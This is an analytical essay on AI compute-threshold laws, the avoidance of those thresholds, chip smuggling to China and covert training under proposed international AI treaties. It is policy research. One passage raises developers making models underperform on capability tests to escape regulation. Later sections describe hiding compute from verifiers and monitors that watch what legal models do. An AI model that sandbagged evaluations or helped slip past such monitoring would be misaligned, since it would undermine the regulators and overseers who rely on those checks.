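The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The European Commission enforces the duties with fines from August 2, 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 2 per cent of the roughly $60 million it costs to rent chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Summaries of New York's law differ. BillTrack50 gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation.

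Fines deter developers from filing false reports or neglecting their duties, but not from staying under the threshold, which is legal. Heavier duties and fines make staying under it more attractive.

The loss of ability is the main deterrent to avoidance. Mertens and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of its size. Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that would score 69 per cent on their test. If it stops at 10^26 to escape California's law, the score falls to about 56 per cent, a serious handicap in a competitive market. But a developer that trims a run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP loses less than one percentage point. Avoidance will therefore mostly involve models that would have been just above a threshold, which is tolerable if the largest models are the most dangerous. Distillation and reinforcement learning make avoidance more attractive by recovering some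 of the lost ability.

Leading developers would probably save little by avoiding the thresholds. California's legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and the state's law lets them put the required reports in documents they publish anyway. A smaller company near the European threshold, with no safety staff, would save more by staying under it.

Pistillo and Villalobos explain how developers could use each technique to stay below a threshold, but they don't name any that have. Intent would be hard to prove because training with less compute also saves money. Most of the 2026 Claude models would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, but that isn't evidence of avoidance, because Anthropic had good commercial reasons to train efficiently and published the data itself. A cluster of models just below a threshold would be more suspicious,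 but outsiders can't check for this while most developers keep their training compute secret.

### Designating models below the threshold

For a trigger threshold, leakage means risky models missed. A regulator can reduce it without moving the threshold if it has the power to designate individual models below it:

risky models missed = risky models below the threshold × (1 − share designated)

Suppose developers release 40 models a year just below the threshold and one in 20 has a serious fault. Two faulty models a year would then avoid the legal duties. If the regulator finds and designates three-quarters of the faulty models, only one every two years would avoid them. Lowering the threshold far enough to cover the faulty models would mean examining all 40.

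The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific advisers, provided that the model is about as capable as the leading models or has a comparable impact. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation. If a developer crosses 10^25 FLOP without notifying the Commission and the model is later designated, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold, and the developer may also be fined.

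Designation works well against avoidance because a model that stays under the threshold is still on sale, and anyone can test it. The more capability a developer preserves while cutting compute, the more the model stands out in those tests. But the tests often come after release, when it may be too late to recall a model whose weights are public.

The Commission also compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time, and it expects the level of ability required for designation to rise. A model that a leading developer trains just under the threshold is a good candidate for designation, but a dangerous model trained with little compute and two years behind the leaders may not be, unless its impact qualifies it. Designation therefore addresses avoidance much better than it addresses falling compute requirements.

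An early draft of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording would have kept the level of ability that triggered the law fixed as methods improved, but it would have left developers to judge their own models before testing them.

SB 53 contains neither provision. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but any update requires the legislature to act. New York's financial regulator has broad rulemaking power, which may let it respond faster. At the federal level, Representative Nathaniel Moran's proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department decide which models are capable enough to cover, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces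 AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers would then gain nothing by reducing their training compute, but they might be tempted to make their models do badly on capability tests.

### Duties for companies instead of models

A law can also base a developer's duties on its size and apply them to all its AI work. The developer couldn't then avoid those duties by distilling a model or dividing its compute among several smaller models. Size would also be easier for the regulator to check, since large companies already keep audited accounts, while few outsiders can verify a count of operations.

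However, revenue is a poor guide to what a new company can build, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product has almost no revenue. The $500 million test in California and New York also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that first passes that amount in 2027 becomes a large developer only in 2028. Both laws include the revenue of affiliates, so a parent company cannot avoid the threshold by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But affiliates have to be under common control, so two companies that only share some investors count separately.

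A spending test would cover a wealthy laboratory that has no revenue. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the act as first signed defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training compute. Companies can manipulate spending too, for example by buying compute from a friendly supplier at a discount. SB 1047 dealt with this by valuing compute at average market prices. A fixed dollar limit also allows more computation as chips improve. At the rental prices used here, $100 million buys about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and if hardware improves 1.3-fold a year, it will buy about 2.8 × 10^26 in two years.

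California and New York impose their full duties only on developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue limit, so a developer can avoid those duties by staying below either. A well-funded laboratory with revenue below the limit would still owe California's basic duties if it trained above 10^26 operations, but the law's penalties apply only to large developers. Applying the full duties to developers that meet either condition would close these gaps, but it would also cover large companies that train nothing dangerous.

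The combined test does protect small developers, which is also Transformer's main argument for compute thresholds. If every new model needed expensive tests for dangerous abilities, start-ups would struggle to pay, and most of the models tested would be obviously harmless. Compute is closely tied to cost, so a high threshold places the burden on companies that can afford it. Transformer objects that the alternatives to compute predict ability less well, and that regulators can measure many of them, such as the number of users, only after release. The timing objection doesn't apply to revenue, because a company knows last year's revenue before it starts training.

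The argument about start-ups is strong at 10^26 FLOP, where renting the compute alone costs about $60 million. At the European threshold, the rent is about $6 million and falling, an amount many start-ups can raise. Transformer proposes increasing the threshold slowly in response, but that would also exempt models as capable as those the threshold covers today.

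## Chip smuggling to China as a measured leak

Chip smugglers have to hide what they do, unlike developers who trim a training run to stay below a legal threshold, but prosecutors and journalists have exposed enough smuggling for analysts to estimate how many American AI chips have reached China illegally. This is the best-documented leak from any compute control. The argument for tolerating leaks also fits the American export controls unusually well, because their purpose is to slow a rival, and a control that leaks can still partly do that.

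### What the controls forbid

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits and ended those sales. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had plenty of memory but about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of the H200, then the company's best chip.

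By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese customers legally bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents of chips designed to stay under the limits, including a similar model from AMD. That is nearly as much compute as ChinaTalk thinks smugglers delivered. Avoidance therefore weakened the controls about as much as evasion did, and better enforcement could not have prevented the legal purchases.

The US has since relaxed some limits. It required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 if the US government received a 25 per cent fee. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect in January. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS now reviews applications case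 by case instead of presuming refusal. The performance limit is about 1.3 H100s per chip. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain forbidden.

### Estimating what got through

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world stock and roughly a third of the AI compute in China. At the top of the interval, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

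The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips diverted from legal supply chains and the other on chips that traders resell inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

For diversion, Epoch AI listed the cases in indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. It discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then divided by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light:

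smuggled compute = alleged diversion × share that reached China ÷ detection rate

In a simplified version of the calculation, the result depends heavily on the last term. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the chips in the Supermicro case, between none and all of the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed, and about 80 per cent of what remains after these adjustments. Taking the middle of each range leaves about 150,000 H100e.

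| Detection rate | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can produce nearly the whole range. The report's main text puts that rate at 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, though a note gives the upper end as 60 per cent. The median draws on estimates that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI prefers these comparisons to drug smuggling because catching one chip smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments. This reasoning is sensible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

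The resale calculation multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips a year for each. It then allowed for buyers who arrange their own imports, who probably account for less than a fifth of the trade. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages random draws from the two distributions, which makes the combined interval narrower than either one. This narrowing is fully justified only if the errors are independent, and they partly overlap. Several cases appear in both lists, and some chips that reporters saw on sale in 2025 may be the same ones that prosecutors accuse Supermicro's employees of diverting. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

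Trade records provide a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion gap consists of servers with as much compute per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, it amounts to about 180,000 H100e. This figure covers only Malaysia and may include known cases, but it makes a total in the hundreds of thousands more plausible.

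### Three estimates that share their evidence

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, the first of the three main estimates. ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025. The table gives medians in H100 equivalents (H100e), with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
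|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | About 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The first row uses Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure, which allows for older and slower chips. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as a full H100.

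Epoch AI's total is about 47 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in computing power but only 23 per cent higher in number of chips. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each with the computing power of around 2.5 H100s.

The three estimates share sources and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of CNAS's method for its resale calculation. All three also depend on largely the same news reports, and new reports can change the estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

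Another case of that size could change the estimates again. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that the technology publication The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed moved around 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify the allegation. The chips were allegedly H100s, H200s and some A100s, while those missing in Epoch AI's Megaspeed case were mostly Blackwells, so the two allegations may largely concern different chips.

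### Large schemes and small lots

Sorted by size, the cases in Epoch AI's diversion list look like this:

| Size of case (H100e) | Cases | Total H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | 2 | 252,000 | 89% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 7 | 28,000 | 10% |
| Under 1,000 | 3 | 150 | Under 0.1% |

Taken at face value, the dominance of the two largest cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, supports the argument that large-scale evasion needs large channels, which are easier to notice.

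But both large figures are uncertain. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of chips to a front company, but explicitly state in the indictment that only $510 million worth, or about 29,000 H100e, reached China, in April and May 2025. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the at least 136,000 chips the company imported and the roughly 86,000 Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. It doesn't show where the rest went. If only the $510 million worth from Supermicro and none of Megaspeed's chips reached China, the large schemes' share falls from 89 per cent to about half.

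Known cases are also a biased sample, because a billion-dollar scheme attracts more attention than a trader with 200 chips. If investigators and journalists had exposed 60 per cent of the compute in large schemes but only 10 per cent in smaller ones, the true totals would be 420,000 H100e and about 280,000 H100e. These rates are invented, but the combined total is close to Epoch AI's median, and small schemes account for 40 per cent of it, compared with 11 per cent of the compute in known cases. Known cases could instead underrepresent large schemes, because a state agency or a large company that buys only for itself has no need to advertise.

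Small lots appear to be common in the Chinese market. CNAS found 132 online listings for restricted chips in December 2024. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 as separate cards. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the American nonprofit C4ADS traced sales of only 56 chips to Chinese universities and research institutes over about half a year. C4ADS (2026) warns that its count covers only chips that the documents explicitly mention, so it almost certainly understates the volume.

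Small traders could have supplied a training run near the size of the American reporting thresholds. Ten average server listings would provide the 11,600 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need 116,000, more than the entire stock of about 100,000 implied by the listings. A buyer who wanted a run larger than any known today would have needed a large smuggling scheme or much more time.

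### Enforcement since 2025

People noticed the large channels, but often too late or without stopping them. Nvidia says it had put Megaspeed on a list of blocked customers by the summer of 2025, according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times. Shipping records show that more than $800 million worth of technology containing Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed over the following eight months. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on compliance with trade rules.

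According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, Nvidia and Supermicro often left checks on buyers to local salespeople, and prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. This weakens the claim that large evasion is hard because it is conspicuous, since a visible scheme can still succeed if the people who can see it profit from the sales.

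Prosecutions have become more frequent. GZERO Media counts roughly six smuggling cases brought by the US Justice Department. In October 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of another computer supplier with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers. In August Taiwan charged several people, including an Nvidia employee, over 74 servers worth about $40 million. Singapore has charged four people and four companies with fraud in related cases, and Singapore and the United States are still investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that smuggling was taking place, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

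Authorities have intercepted much less than they have investigated. Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since 2025. Its customs officers seized 72 servers in June 2026, and the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that they seized another 30 in October. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the value of seizures linked to the same group at more than $25 million. At about $18,000 per H100e, the price in the Supermicro case, that is roughly 1,400 H100e, or 0.3 per cent of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in 2025.

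A government trying to slow China can prevent the next shipment if it detects smuggling after delivery, but it can't recover the chips already delivered, because China doesn't forbid their sale.

Fines may not deter much either, though prison sentences presumably deter more. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, $252 million for illegal exports to China. This was twice the value of the goods, which BIS's *News and Updates* describes as the legal maximum. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a gross profit of 50 to 100 per cent of their value. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine at the legal maximum is 50 per cent of the chips' value, which only cancels the smallest of these profits, even if the authorities can collect the fine from a front company.

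CNAS also blames a shortage of money. It estimates that smugglers probably earned $140 million from three reported cases, more than double BIS's annual budget for enforcing export controls. It recommends rewards for whistleblowers and supported a White House request to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million.

### Checking where chips are

CNAS's most direct proposal is to use software to verify where chips are. BIS could make this a condition of export licences, requiring owners outside the United States to show periodically that their chips were not in China. If a chip stopped responding, officials would know which exporter had sold it and to whom.

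The Megaspeed case shows why such checks should work best against large schemes. If 50,000 of a company's 136,000 chips are missing, five random checks have about a 90 per cent chance of hitting at least one of them. A location system would do better because it could check every chip automatically. A missing chip doesn't prove smuggling, since it may be in storage or under repair, but tens of thousands of missing chips would be hard to explain that way.

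At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the location and identity of their chips. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that it will also hire three senior compliance officers and continue its inspections. These measures are a useful start, but they leave much of the enforcement to the company that sells the chips. They also don't address chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to cooperate, or chips that Chinese companies use in permitted locations.

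### Routes that need no smuggling

Renting abroad has probably given Chinese companies more compute than smuggling has. ChinaTalk divides its estimate of 2.8 million H100e as follows:

| Source | Median H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
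| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

Smuggled chips are 16 per cent of this total, or about 22 per cent with Epoch AI's higher median. Epoch AI's figure of a third leaves out chips outside China. A second ChinaTalk study estimated demand instead of supply and also arrived at 2.8 million. The match is weak evidence because ChinaTalk got there by calculating that China needed at least 558,000 H100e, then multiplying by five on the assumption that only 20 per cent of the chips were working at any moment.

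The export controls restricted where chips went, not who used them, so most of this renting was legal. In Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, large Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use rented chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Those delays would be a problem if a single run had to combine chips in China and Malaysia, but not if all the chips were in Malaysia and only the engineers were in China. A White House adviser said in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. China's embassy called such accusations unfounded.

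The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, forecast that Chinese companies' access to foreign cloud compute would grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The American rule of November 2026 came after that forecast and could prevent much of the growth.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that data centres already giving Chinese companies more compute than the rule allows have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The Standard reports that the restrictions have already largely cut Chinese laboratories off from newer chips, but it seems too early to know whether they have. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access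 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) says that Commerce could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

Permitted sales could soon exceed smuggling too. The Korea Times reports that American companies have approval to sell about 880,000 H200s and similar chips to China. The H200 is about as fast as the H100, so these chips amount to at least 880,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. They may not all be delivered, because China discourages such purchases, although it made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

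Chinese factories are growing more slowly than Huawei's plans might suggest, mainly because they lack high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own 2028 supply of this memory, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Smuggled components are therefore much less useful to China than smuggled finished chips.

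### Have the controls lost their purpose?

In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, suggested holding China's total AI compute to 10 per cent of America's, which gives a numerical standard for how much smuggling is tolerable. If 72 per cent of the world's 20 million H100e were in the United States at the end of 2025, China's limit would have been 1.44 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories, which would have left room for 240,000 smuggled H100e, or 1.2 per cent of the world stock. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval for smuggled compute, 290,000, exceeds that. Adding the median estimate would put China at about 13 per cent of the American total, compared with 8 per cent without smuggling.

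ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects that China's total compute matters less than how much of it any one developer controls. China's chips are spread among fiercely competing companies. If one laboratory had all 660,000 smuggled H100e, it would have 39 per cent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and, by the earlier square-root assumption, would work at about 62 per cent of OpenAI's speed. If four laboratories divided the chips equally, each would work at about 31 per cent of OpenAI's speed. A government that wants to halve its rival's speed could therefore tolerate the leak if the chips were divided this way, but not if one laboratory had them all.

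China's largest data centres also remain small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site at 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts, with a capital cost of $6.4 billion, and expects it to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computation per watt, and reports that Epoch AI doesn't expect the gap to close this decade.

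Horinger is small beside Colossus 2, but its 81,000 H100e could in principle perform 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, more than Grok 4 used. Huawei's chips may not achieve this in practice, but the site is still sizeable for training a model. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute equals about eight sites the size of Horinger.

The lag between Chinese and American models is a better measure of whether the controls have worked. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports IFP's estimate that American models are about 6.5 months ahead. The United States has roughly 16 times as much training compute, which would put it 13 months ahead if distillation had not closed half of that gap.

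These figures allow a rough estimate of what the smuggled chips were worth. Assume that the lag grows by the same amount each time the ratio of American to Chinese compute doubles. Without smuggled chips, that ratio would rise by some factor k, and

extra lag = 13 months × ln(k) ÷ ln(16)

| Smuggled compute (H100e) | Share of compute inside China | Extra lag without smuggling | If distillation recovers half |
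|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| 660,000 | 35% | 2 months | 1 month |
| 1.6 million | 57% | 4 months | 2 months |

The true effect could be smaller, because Chinese laboratories also train on rented chips. It could be larger if they use the smuggled chips, which are among their best, mainly for training. There is some evidence that they do. Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) quotes Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that published models carry traces of the chips that trained them and that four Chinese laboratories used Blackwells for their newest models. But these traces don't show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

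On these figures, smuggling removed some but not all of the controls' value, and distillation, which needs no smuggled chips, reduced the United States' lead more than smuggling did.

The controls' contribution to the lead is harder to estimate. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their main Chinese rivals. China would probably have less compute even with unrestricted sales, although its companies might spend more if they could buy the best chips. The high price of smuggled chips is evidence that the controls impose a cost. CNAS also found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips.

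Jensen Huang argues that the controls will backfire by helping Chinese chipmakers grow. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, but the company still produces far too little to replace Nvidia. For now, Washington's licensing decisions could matter about as much as smuggling. By the same formula, adding the 880,000 approved chips to the compute inside China at the end of 2025 would shorten the lag before distillation by nearly two months.

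## Secret training under an international limit

The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 probably shortened the United States' lead by a month or two. The same 660,000 H100e would matter far more under a worldwide ban on large training runs. A single owner could use them to perform 5.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than ten times the compute used to train Grok 4, while everyone who obeyed the ban did no large training runs.

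Two detailed proposals address leaks of this kind. MIRI's draft treaty would stop nearly all AI progress and depends on finding the chips. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let AI advance slowly under joint supervision and depends more on a secret project being too slow to matter before the agreement has achieved its purpose.

### The numbers in MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would run the agreement through a small council so that they could change the agreement's thresholds quickly.

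The cap of 10^24 FLOP is a deliberately cautious guess. MIRI compares choosing it to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. MIRI would accept models somewhat better than today's if it knew they were safe. It describes the cap as a gamble that this much compute is too little to create superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the treaty starts.

Those methods will have improved by then. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote, and one of those years has already passed. If methods improve at the historical rate of threefold a year, a run at the cap would by then produce a model as capable as one that took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI chose the cap. MIRI thinks recent progress has been much faster.

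Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. Monitors would probably check them against a list of permitted algorithms that predate the treaty and report any newer algorithm as a violation. MIRI chose 10^22 partly so that hobbyists wouldn't exceed the threshold by accident. A second risk of this threshold is that secret research after the treaty begins could make 10^22 FLOP enough for superintelligence.

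A cluster at the registration limit of 16 H100s needs about 730 days to reach the cap but only about a week to pass the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. MIRI doubts that inspectors can reliably monitor clusters of that size, so for anyone with a handful of chips, compliance with the lower threshold is close to voluntary.

Scher and colleagues expect some leakage of this sort but think it too small to support a serious project. That is reasonable for a few enthusiasts with a rack of servers, but not for a government that has hidden 500,000 H100e, which could in principle perform 10^24 FLOP in 33 minutes. The low cap leaves a wide safety margin when people obey it, but it doesn't protect against a state that ignores it. MIRI acknowledges that large covert clusters would remain a problem whatever the thresholds are.

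### Why the treaty restricts research too

Better training methods would undermine a fixed cap even if nobody hid any chips. The draft treaty therefore also forbids research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The table shows how much compute a developer would need, using methods from the treaty's first day, to match a model trained at the cap ten years later.

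| Yearly improvement in methods during the ban | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 10^24 FLOP |
| 1.2-fold | 6 × 10^24 |
| 1.5-fold | 6 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 6 × 10^28 |

Over a long halt, the research ban matters at least as much as the cap. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, a training run at the cap after a decade would be equivalent to nearly three times the compute of GPT-4. If the ban didn't slow progress at all, the same run would be equivalent to more than 100 times the compute of Grok 4, and 16 unregistered H100s could complete it in two years.

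The research ban is also much harder to check. Inspectors can count chips, but under Scher and colleagues' proposal they would have to rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research. The compute rules help only a little, because an experiment below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval. Researchers could test many new ideas at that size, although they would probably miss those that help only in large runs.

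MIRI also points out that verifying a research ban gets harder if AI systems that can do AI research become widespread, presumably because a secret project then needs fewer human researchers who might talk. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Scher and colleagues think their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that further advances could weaken it. They also don't think the political will exists yet.

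### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 scenario in which AI ends in disaster, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan aims to delay superintelligence to 2040 so that the world is ready for it. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. *Plan A* is a story about the next 14 years, with long technical supplements, and the AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan.

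They most want to avoid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres that each side can audit. Developers may keep training stronger models, but only up to a ceiling on ability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and use the resulting systems to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

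Plan A differs from the draft treaty in two ways that matter for secret training. Under Plan A, legal compute keeps growing very quickly, and developers have to publish their research so that everyone can see what their rivals are doing and companies have less reason to race for secrets.

Rodriguez and Cox report that the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. They give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

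### How much a government could hide

The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates how much of the world's AI compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal, and competent American enforcement. The 80 per cent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world total. The median is about 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. In one branch of the story, China hides a smaller project under a hydroelectric dam, with about 500,000 H100e out of a world total of about 200 million.

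| Case | H100e | Share of 200 million | 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 200,000 | 0.1% | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Story branch | 500,000 | 0.25% | 4.3 × 10^27 |
| Median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| High end | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 2.4 × 10^28 |

Even the low end would allow a training run more than three times the size of Grok 4's. All four cases are failures under a prohibition at any of the proposed caps.

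The median of 1.5 million chips seems a better planning figure than 500,000, which doesn't look pessimistic. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought more than 500,000 chips into China by the end of 2025, three years before the deal begins in the story. Those chips are scattered among many companies, and some will have failed by 2029. But a government that wanted a secret stock could start by quietly buying them up, and they disappeared from American records long ago.

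Even very accurate verification would leave some compute unverified. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes the plan's target for declared data centres as 99.99 per cent confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9 per cent of the compute. The remaining 0.1 per cent of 200 million H100e is 200,000 H100e, the same as the low end of the estimate for hidden chips.

### Why the authors expect it to take a decade

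*Plan A* accepts that a leak this large is possible, but argues that it would be too slow to use. *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, reports a calculation that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In the version of the story where nobody agrees to slow down, superintelligence arrives about a year after the point at which Plan A would have paused, so one reader was baffled that a secret project would need ten years or more to do the same work.

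AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the secret project has very little of it: 500,000 H100e, while about half of the world's 200 million are used for AI research. A team member adds in the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a review of the plan and its critics, that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal, and would struggle to use the powerful legal models for its research because monitors watch what those models do.

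The authors also estimate, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same rule works in reverse, the delay is easy to approximate:

time needed = years of work left × 5^(log10 of the compute disadvantage)

By this calculation, one year of work would take 10.8 years at a 30-fold disadvantage. This rough reconstruction is much simpler than the paper's model, but it shows that "more than a decade" follows from the paper's assumptions and depends heavily on them. The last column below instead uses the square-root assumption from Gan's model of a pause.

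| Compute disadvantage | Five times slower per tenfold | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5 years | 3.2 years |
| 30-fold | 10.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 100-fold | 25 years | 10 years |

If 500,000 H100e is a thirtieth of what a leading laboratory had, that laboratory had 15 million. A project with the median 1.5 million would then have a tenth as much, and would need five years by the paper's rule, or about three with the square root, so I wouldn't treat the decade as a safe lower limit.

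The team member estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected. In the same comment, they put the chance that the deal collapses or badly degrades by then at about 50 per cent, so on these estimates ordinary politics is a bigger threat to Plan A than hidden chips.

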